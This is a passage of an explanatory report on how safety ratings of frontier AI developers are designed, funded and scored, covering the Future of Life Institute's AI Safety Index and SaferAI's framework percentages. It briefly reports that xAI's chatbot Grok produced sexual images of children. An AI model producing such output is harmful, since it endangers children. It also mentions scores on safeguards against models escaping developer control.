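# Safety ratings for AI developers: how they are designed, who pays for them and who is left unrated

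## What a safety rating is and what its designers must decide

A safety rating is a judgement of how safely a firm operates, expressed as a grade, a score, or a pass or fail. Governments have rated transport companies this way for decades, and several groups now publish ratings of the companies that build advanced AI. The designers of a rating must first settle what it judges, what evidence it uses, what happens after a bad rating, who pays and how many firms the rater can assess. These early decisions may have lasting effects. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's first decisions, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their safety documents must be, to shape how it handles AI risk for years.

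The firms in question are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Laws define them mainly by computing power. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold, while the European Union's is ten times lower, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over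 200 by 2030.

Much of what outsiders can read about these companies' precautions comes from their safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by late 2025. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares them with an ideal framework built around if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the developer must have safeguards of a certain strength in place, or pause if it can't supply them. California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework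 is still the developer's own account of itself, so someone else has to do the rating.

### Ratings, licences, inspections and accident records

These four are easy to confuse, but the rules for American trucking define each step separately. A new trucking company gets a registration number, which works as a licence to haul goods between states. Within a year an official carries out a "safety audit", which produces no rating, according to *§ 385.3 Definitions and acronyms* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules. Meanwhile, roadside inspectors check individual trucks and drivers, and crashes go into a separate tally. A rating comes only from a compliance review, in which investigators examine the company's records and practices and reach a conclusion about the company as a whole. The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), keeps a public record on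 each company that lists the roadside results, the crashes and "the safety rating (if any)" as separate items.

The three possible ratings depend on a company's "safety management controls", the systems and procedures it uses to comply with the rules. A "satisfactory" company has adequate controls that work. A "conditional" company lacks adequate controls, and listed safety failures could result. An "unsatisfactory" company lacks them and those failures have already happened. A company can therefore get a poor rating before anything has gone wrong, for weaknesses that an accident record alone would not show.

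The same rules have a fourth, equally important term, "unrated", for a company to which the regulator has assigned no rating. Such a company has neither passed nor failed. Investigators may even have visited it, since a review that covers only part of a company's operations can end without a rating.

### The design choices

A rater can judge the firm, its product or the body that oversees it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, grades firms, so it can cover matters such as whistleblower protection that no test of a model would reveal. Rankings based on tests score individual models, so each new release needs a new score. An open-weight model may also behave differently after the test, because anyone can download and alter its parameters. Judging the overseer saves the most labour. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, puts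 other countries' aviation authorities into one of two categories instead of examining every foreign airline itself.

Designers must also decide how many outcomes a rating can have. A pass-fail scheme has two, and a graded scheme has three or more. In 2016 the truck regulator proposed replacing its three ratings, in use since 1982 according to Safety+Health, with a single finding of "unfit". It later withdrew the plan but returned to the question in the Federal Register's *Safety Fitness Determinations* (2023), a call for public comment. There it pointed out that, with only an "unfit" finding, a company that had passed a review would look the same as one that nobody had reviewed. Grades preserve that distinction, but they also let a rater put off a decision. In the same notice, the regulator objected that a company rated "conditional" may keep operating even where reviewers have found breakdowns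 in several areas.

A firm's result under an absolute standard depends only on its own conduct, while its place in a ranking also depends on how other firms behave. The truck regulator calculates both kinds of result from the data it collects on the road, and uses each company's percentile among companies of similar size to decide which to investigate. That seems a sensible use of a ranking, because investigators have to start somewhere, but a ranking is a poor reason to shut a firm down, because some firm always comes last. A ranking can also make a firm look better than it is. The Future of Life Institute grades on absolute standards, and its top company in 2026 got a C+, which a plain ranking would have shown only as first place.

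Gathering evidence takes most of the work, and every kind of evidence has limits. Documents are easy to collect, but Stelling and colleagues, who score companies on their safety frameworks alone, acknowledge that a careful developer with little on paper may score below one that breaks its detailed promises. Surveys can cover what companies do not publish, provided the companies reply; five of nine did for the 2026 index. Tests measure a model's behaviour directly, but only the behaviour that testers thought to look for. Site visits let an investigator compare a company's policy with its records, but they take a lot of staff time.

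Accidents are the most direct evidence of harm, and US truck ratings include a crash rate per million miles. But accident records are very weak evidence about rare harms. A firm with a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident each year has about a 77 per cent chance of going five years without one (0.95 to the fifth power), and its record would then look the same as that of a firm running no risk. Waiting for enough accidents to produce useful statistics would be unacceptable for the risks defined as "catastrophic" in California's law, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

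The rule for combining the items can change the result. On the American grade-point scale, where an A counts 4 and an F counts 0, a firm with an A in five categories and an F in the sixth averages 20 ÷ 6, or 3.3, which is a B+. The Future of Life Institute averages its six category grades in this way. If failing one category meant failing overall, the same firm would fail. The truck regulator converts violations into points and points into a rating for each of six factors. One unsatisfactory factor among five satisfactory ones makes the company conditional overall, and a second makes it unsatisfactory.

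Averaging assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. That is plausible for privacy and the labelling of AI-generated images, but much less so for computer security, where a thief needs only one way in. Some items call for taking the higher of two scores, as Stelling and colleagues do where a company could reach the same goal by either of two routes. There is a case for keeping any scoring rule simple. The truck regulator built a more elaborate statistical model for choosing which companies to investigate, then rejected it, partly because no company could have worked out its own result.

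A rater must also decide what to publish. Customers, journalists and job applicants can act on a published rating. But firms may share more information if it stays confidential, and confidentiality keeps security details from attackers. Most schemes publish some information and withhold the rest. The Future of Life Institute publishes average grades but keeps each reviewer's grades private. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, with the full report going to state officials and a redacted summary to the public.

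A bad rating may cause no more than embarrassment. The Future of Life Institute has no legal power over anyone and aims to create "reputational pressure". Markets can add to that pressure. *FMCSA balancing the scales for fleets challenging bad Safer data* (2026) describes how shippers, brokers and insurers look up a trucking company's safety data before they deal with it. The most severe consequence is a ban. A US trucking company with a final finding of "unfit" must stop interstate work from the 61st day, or the 46th if it carries passengers or dangerous goods.

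The more serious a rating's consequences, the more formal the procedure behind it must be. In 1997 a federal appeals court threw out a trucking company's conditional rating because the agency's formula, though public, had never been put into its regulations. A regulator that can close a business has to write its method into law first and is then bound by it, while a nonprofit can change its method between editions.

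### Who pays

Raters have four main sources of money, each with a standard complaint against it.

A rater funded by taxes is financially independent of the firms it rates, but it depends on a legislature for its budget. The truck regulator gives staffing levels as one reason it can assess so few companies. Fees on the whole industry can rise as the industry grows, and firms pay them whether or not they like their ratings. Critics' usual objection to such fees is that a regulator funded by an industry comes to treat the industry as its client, a problem known as capture.

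The rated firm can pay for its own rating, as in financial auditing and credit ratings. This model expands easily because each new firm pays its own fee. It also gives a third-party auditor (an assessor independent of both the firm and the government) a reason to be lenient, since the client can hire someone else next year. Experimental evidence on who pays the auditor supports this suspicion.

Nonprofit raters usually depend on donations. Donors can stop giving, and they may hold strong views about the industry. Donor-funded raters also generally have no power to demand documents. A rater can have a conflict of interest even without charging the companies it rates. For example, Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the nonprofit behind their ratings, helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company and one of the twelve they scored.

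### How many firms a rater can reach

Whatever the source of the money, it limits coverage, the share of the eligible group that holds a current rating. If a rater issues R ratings a year and each stays valid for V years, no more than R × V ratings can be in force at any moment. With N eligible firms, that gives

coverage ≤ (R × V) ÷ N

with 100 per cent as the natural maximum. Actual coverage will often be lower, because some firms get a second rating before the first has run out.

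Take an invented scheme that issues 500 ratings a year, each valid for three years, in an industry of 30,000 firms. At most 1,500 ratings are in force, so coverage cannot exceed 5 per cent, and at least 28,500 firms are unrated. The rater can change any of the three numbers:

| Change | Ratings a year | Validity | Eligible firms | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 3 years | 30,000 | 5% |
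| Twice the staff | 1,000 | 3 years | 30,000 | 10% |
| Twice the validity | 500 | 6 years | 30,000 | 10% |
| Only the 3,000 largest firms | 500 | 3 years | 3,000 | 50% |

Hiring more staff is expensive. If output rises in step with staff, rating all 30,000 firms would take twenty times as many people. Keeping ratings valid for longer costs nothing, but the average rating in force would then be three years old instead of one and a half. In American trucking, ratings never expire. The regulator reviewed only about 2 per cent of companies in 2019, and it worries that people read an old "satisfactory" as approval of what a company does today.

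Narrowing the group of firms is the easiest change to make, but it does nothing for the safety of the firms that drop out. While California's bill was before the legislature, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Any coverage figure for "large" developers depends on that threshold.

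A rater can also raise R without hiring by reducing the work each rating takes. The truck regulator's 2016 plan would have let it assess about 75,000 companies a month, many without a visit, by using inspection and crash data it already held.

The formula appears to give a higher ceiling on coverage for frontier AI, because the field has few firms. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies twice a year. If each grade counts as valid for six months, the ceiling is 18 × 0.5 ÷ 9, or 100 per cent. A much longer validity period would be hard to defend in this industry, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell from a D to an F between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. The least certain figure in the calculation is the nine companies, a number the Institute chose itself. If 90 developers were eligible, the same amount of work would cover 10 per cent of them.

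## The AI Safety Index: letter grades from a volunteer panel

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, seven outside experts grade the safety practices of nine AI companies from A to F. It is the fourth edition since December 2024, and the institute still listed it as current in early December 2026. Five of the companies are American-owned (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one, Mistral, is French.

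### What the panel grades

Institute staff collect facts about each company under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The last column shows the best grade any company got in 2026.

| Domain | Indicators | Two examples | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; rewards for outsiders who find flaws | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks; military use of the company's AI | B- |
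| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies risks; who inside it is responsible for them | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans; monitoring of models used inside the company | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | The company's legal structure; its whistleblowing policy | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to its chatbot; reporting serious incidents | B+ |

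For Safety Frameworks the institute borrows its indicators from SaferAI, whose own percentage scores put the same firms in a different order.

Most of the evidence comes from companies' own publications, such as policies, research papers and the technical documents that accompany new models. Staff add news reports, benchmark results and survey answers. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent the reviewers a grading sheet for each domain the same day. Each sheet lists the staff's findings on each company for every indicator, with a summary of the relevant laws. Voluntary safety promises are less common in China, where companies often follow draft rules and official standards instead, so the Future of Life Institute explains those rules and standards to reviewers who may not know them.

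A reviewer then gives each company one letter per domain. The sheets describe what each letter means. In governance, an A requires clear, enforceable accountability at every level, and an F means no credible accountability. Reviewers grade only the domains they have expertise in, and they decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.

This freedom lets experts concentrate on what they think matters most, but it also lets them read the same facts differently. The staff had found no public reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and almost no information about the companies' policies. Some reviewers concluded that there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reported failures.

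The Future of Life Institute chooses companies by starting with the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences. It then considers whether a company is still investing in frontier models, and it aims to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Companies from the previous edition usually stay in. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the leaderboard in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's ambitious research. Many smaller developers remain unrated.

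In April the institute also emailed every company a survey of about 35 questions, nearly half of them on whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous survey. The replies can include information that outsiders would not otherwise learn. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

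### Results in 2026 and the three earlier editions

The first edition, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. The institute added DeepSeek in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), Alibaba Cloud in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) and Mistral in 2026.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
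| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
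| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The weakest domain in 2026 was Existential Safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. Reviewers credited the three leaders mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers, but found that even they had no explicit strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. In Risk Assessment, reviewers complained that no company had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety tests. xAI failed Current Harms, where reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children.

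### How marks become a letter

The scores in brackets are on the grade-point scale, where a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and a D- 0.7. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain before it averages the six domains. It does not spell out how it turns the result back into a letter, but all 30 overall grades in the table fit one rule: a company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+, although it lies 0.04 below a B- and 0.36 above the bottom of the C+ range. xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- starts at 0.7. (In one passage the institute calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+, but its scorecard has a C, as the rule requires.)

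Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised the grades of six of the nine companies in 2026. Anthropic would have received a B-, and only Mistral would have failed.

The domain letters seem to follow the same rule, so nobody can calculate the overall scores from them. Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, below its published overall score of 2.66.

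A single reviewer can also affect a company's letter. If k reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a company's mark by d points, the overall score moves by

d ÷ (6 × k)

because the mark is first one of k in the domain, and the domain is then one of six. The table shows what happens if one reviewer raises one company by a full letter, or 1 point, in a single domain.

| Reviewers in the domain | Change in overall score | Letters that could change |
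|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.024 | OpenAI from C to C+ |
| 4 | 0.042 | OpenAI as above; Anthropic from C+ to B- |
| 3 | 0.056 | OpenAI and Anthropic as above; xAI from F to D- |

In the other direction, one harsher mark could take Google DeepMind from a C to a C-, even with all seven reviewers grading.

The institute does not say how many reviewers graded each domain, and it keeps their individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may make reviewers franker about companies they deal with professionally, but outsiders cannot tell how much the panel agreed. A C+ could be the grade every reviewer gave, or the average of a B+ and a D+.

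### Reading the changes

Some score changes between editions are too small to mean much. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in 2026 after its score dropped 0.03 points, about as much as one reviewer could cause. The drops for xAI (0.52) and DeepSeek (0.55) were far larger. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved.

For the six companies present from the start, the average score rose from 1.25 in December 2024 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63. The overall rise may partly reflect changes to the index. The Future of Life Institute used 42 indicators in 2024, 35 in December 2025 and 37 in 2026. The panel went from seven people to six, then eight, then seven. Only four of the original reviewers served in 2026: the computer scientists David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell, and Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

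The last two editions are easier to compare because they share 35 indicators and six of the seven reviewers in 2026 also served on the winter panel. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both belong to Current Harms, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades rose. Most of the decline among the top companies came from Risk Assessment, where Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+.

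Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from an earlier promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The panel also praised Anthropic's framework as the most detailed of the nine, with defined thresholds and outside review of its risk reports. Some reviewers may have given that more weight, but readers cannot check this without fixed weights or individual reviewers' grades.

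### Who does the work and who pays

The reviewers volunteer their time. A reviewer who graded every domain would give 54 grades (nine companies in six domains) based on 333 entries (nine companies under 37 indicators). The panel received the evidence on 3 June and the report appeared in July, so each reviewer had a few weeks at most.

Paid staff do most of the work. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the institute has more than 35 full-time staff across all its projects. Those projects include political campaigning, such as the multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation it launched in February 2026. Other organisations also contribute to the index. SaferAI shared its evidence on safety frameworks, the AI Whistleblower Initiative helped research whistleblowing policies, and Arena supplied past leaderboards.

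Donations fund the index. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the institute in its early years, according to The American Bazaar. xAI has never scored above a D, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The institute's largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who donated tokens then worth about $665 million. The institute's summary of the 2026 edition doesn't give a separate cost for the index. The panel is unpaid and most of the evidence comes from public sources, so the cost is probably small compared with Buterin's gift, and a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason the index covers only nine companies.

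### Objections to the design

Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing reward companies for cooperating with the institute itself, one for answering the survey and the other for endorsing a statement the institute published in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

If every reviewer gave the ten indicators equal weight, the difference between an A and an F on one of them would be worth 0.4 points in the domain (4 ÷ 10) and about 0.07 points overall (0.4 ÷ 6). xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, so its failure to answer the survey alone could have turned a D- into an F, although it could explain only a small part of xAI's fall since the winter.

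The survey indicator is easier to defend than the one for endorsing the statement. The Future of Life Institute publishes the survey replies in full, so a company that answers gives the public more information. Endorsing the statement is a political position. The institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, but a company could take every precaution on the list and still think a ban unwise. The endorsement indicator seems to have had little effect on the grades. Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive had signed, got a D in the domain, while Anthropic, where six employees but no leaders had signed, got a B+.

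The same objection applies more strongly to the domain's grading scale. To earn an A, a company must publicly advocate stronger safety standards, including in legislatures. The institute campaigns for such laws, so it is grading companies partly on whether they support its side. Lobbying can affect safety, though, and a rater that ignored it would miss something important.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises a similar concern about the panel, several of whose members are known for their worries about advanced AI. The institute says it picks reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and in 2024 it favoured academics over people from industry for that reason. But reviewers who are financially independent can still be biased. A pessimistic panel would probably mark every company down, which would affect the grades more than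 the ranking. A panel that disliked something specific, such as open-weight models, could change the ranking too.

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by NDTV, that the framework does not suit its way of developing AI. It told Axios that its models are open-weight, so the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need, and that the index penalises this approach. This criticism is valid for some indicators. One covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model.

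But most of the indicators have nothing to do with open weights. Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy and the safety framework it promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and both got a C- in Current Harms, where Mistral got an F. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a reply.

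The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. Because the institute relies on public information, it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that does not disclose its good practices. It cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. The index leaves out some important precautions, such as protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. Safety culture is also difficult to observe from outside. Benchmarks miss many harms, including suicides that families blame on chatbots, so the institute regards good benchmark scores as a bare minimum.

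These limitations are serious for anyone who wants to know how safe a company is, but they matter less for the institute's other purpose, which is to pressure companies to improve.

### Whether published grades change behaviour

The best-known evidence on this question comes from restaurants. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a 2003 paper by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that the cards had cut admissions by 20 per cent. It also found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. The study became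 a standard argument for publishing grades of all kinds.

In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital data, added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law, and corrected problems in the original method, and they no longer found the 20 per cent effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the cards appeared, and illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. (If an outbreak raises admissions from 100 to 125, a return to 100 is a 20 per cent fall even without grades.) They found the same "effect" when they ran the analysis on other Southern California counties, none of which had changed their restaurant grading.

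The re-analysis seriously weakens the claim that the cards prevented illness. It does less damage to the finding that scores went up, but higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector may be tempted to round an 89 up to an A.

The restaurant cards also had advantages that the AI Safety Index lacks. Inspectors had visited the kitchens, and diners saw the grade at the door, usually with other restaurants nearby. A business choosing an AI model will look at price and ability first and may never have heard of the index. The index's effect is also harder to measure. Ho and colleagues could look at counties where nothing had changed, but the institute grades nearly all the leading AI companies, so there is no similar ungraded group to compare them with.

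There is little evidence from individual cases that the index has changed companies' practices. Tegmark told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and pointed out that more than half of them now answer it. But he has an obvious interest in the index's success, and he named no practice that a company had changed.

Meta comes closest to a documented response to the index. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published advice to each company on how to raise its score with fairly modest effort. Its advice to Meta included completing the survey, and Meta answered the next one, though that is a small change even if the index prompted it. Meta also expanded its safety framework, and its overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. However, it had changed its AI leadership in 2025, and reviewers linked its greater interest in severe risks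 to the new team.

Anthropic is another possible case. In the December 2025 edition, the institute gave it credit for promising to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by the following summer Anthropic had published it. The promise shows that the subject had come up, but not that Anthropic published the policy because of its grade. The reason may instead have been California's AI law, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025 and which includes protections for whistleblowers.

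There is also evidence against a strong effect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause during the years the institute was grading them. xAI stopped answering the survey after it received a D in the winter.

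## SaferAI's ratings: percentage scores for companies' written safety frameworks

The AI Safety Index takes its indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that also publishes its own ratings. SaferAI scores only the frameworks. In a study published in December 2025 and revised in early 2026, Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies scores between 8 and 34 per cent.

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered everything that companies had published, including research papers. The scale went up to 5, and according to SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, every company was still far from 4, the score for "strong" risk management. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on a new edition, SaferAI was rating only companies' written safety frameworks, using 65 criteria.

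Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence partly because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a paper may describe something a company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described how it searched its models for unexpected dangers. Its framework does not mention the practice, so outsiders cannot tell whether it continues. Counting every document would also favour large companies, which publish more.

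### How a framework gets its score

The criteria come from a model framework that SaferAI proposed earlier in 2025, based on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking.

| Dimension | Criteria | What a company should describe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Which dangers it looks for, and how each could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | How much risk it accepts, and which test results require which safeguards |
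| Risk treatment | 21 | The safeguards, and how it checks that they work |
| Risk governance | 20 | Who decides, who can object and who audits |

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. Every criterion gets one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think the difference between no mention and a bare mention needs more precision than differences in the middle.

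Under the criterion on external auditors, for example, outside experts should review the company's risks, its safeguards and whether it follows its own framework.

- Google DeepMind got 10 per cent. It mentions that it might involve outside experts but promises no audit.
- OpenAI got 50 per cent. It requires outsiders to check its computer security and stress-test its safeguards, but not to check whether it follows the framework.
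- G42, the Emirati company, got 90 per cent. It promises a yearly external audit of its compliance with the framework, and outside advice on its assessments.

This criterion makes up half of the audit group's score. The audit group makes up a fifth of the governance score, and governance makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion therefore carries 2.5 per cent of the overall score, so a company that moves from 10 to 90 on it gains 2 points overall.

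### Results

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
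| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately high. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and compare the young AI industry with industries that developed their safety practices over decades.

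The scores on single criteria are more informative than the totals. Ten of the twelve companies got at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. The only 100 in the study went to Anthropic, for stating how often it would repeat its tests, in months and in growth of computing power. All twelve got 0 on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Nine got 0 on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. The median score for safeguards against a model escaping its developers' control was 6 per cent.

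Cohere may have come last partly because its framework has a different purpose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields instead of concentrating only on catastrophes. Cohere also rejects some of the risks on SaferAI's list because it considers the research into them immature. It nevertheless got the highest score of all, 75 per cent, for explaining how it decides which risks matter most.

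Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. The revised study mentions the new version but does not score it, and no newer scores seem to have followed. Anthropic had 50 per cent on the criterion for pausing development, which counts for 3.25 per cent of the total. If the weaker promise in version 3 cut that score to 10 per cent and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would fall by 1.3 points, to about the same as OpenAI's. Other changes in version 3 could raise the total, so a new score could be higher or lower than the current one.

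### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table, the peer ceiling, is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. It can be much higher than any real company's score, because companies do well on different things. G42 got 90 per cent for having a committee of managers that decides on risk and 0 for having a committee that advises management on risk, while OpenAI's scores were the reverse. If these were the only companies and criteria, and the criteria had equal weight, each company would score 45 per cent and the peer ceiling would be 90 per cent.

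A framework that matched the highest score any company earned on each of the 65 criteria would get 54 per cent, three times the median. The study's summary gives 51 per cent, apparently because it uses OpenAI's 28 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation instead of the combined best score of 39. Stelling and colleagues cite the gap between the median and the combined best score in reply to companies that call stronger commitments impractical, because a competitor has already made each of those commitments.

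The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI companies could copy. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to set a measurable limit on the risk from an AI model, which would leave companies with little to copy.

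The ceiling is probably somewhat higher than one company could reach, because taking the highest of twelve imprecise scores on every criterion tends to select scores that were too generous. Also, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in capability. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easy to make promises about dangerous models they do not expect to build soon.

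### Why Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind

Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but lower in two others. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

Meta's advantage comes from being specific. For each type of risk, its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, and describes how an attacker might cause them. That earned Meta 75 per cent for defining the risk it will tolerate. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent on the same criterion because its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". Google DeepMind did better than Meta on safeguards.

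SaferAI also marks down phrases such as "may consider", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it never promised. Google DeepMind lost points this way during the study when it replaced a commitment to update its safety arguments through further testing with a statement that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework between February and August 2025, and its scores also fell.

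Hedged language can be reasonable, because companies are writing rules for models that do not exist yet, and a rigid promise may turn out to be a bad one. Stelling and colleagues accept flexibility in a document meant for a company's own learning, but object to it in one that regulators and the public are supposed to use as a check. Laws increasingly give frameworks this second role, so the penalty for hedging seems justified, although companies get credit for bold promises until they drop them.

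They attribute the disagreement with other raters to scope, because the others also count research and technical reports on models. Scope cannot be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute also grades safety frameworks separately, and in the same month it gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ using indicators that came from SaferAI. Two groups of experts evidently looked at much the same documents and reached opposite conclusions about which company's framework is better.

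Meta's score is also only slightly higher than Google DeepMind's. If Google DeepMind promised external audits in the same terms as G42, it would gain 2 points and overtake Meta without changing its practices.

### Rating documents and rating conduct

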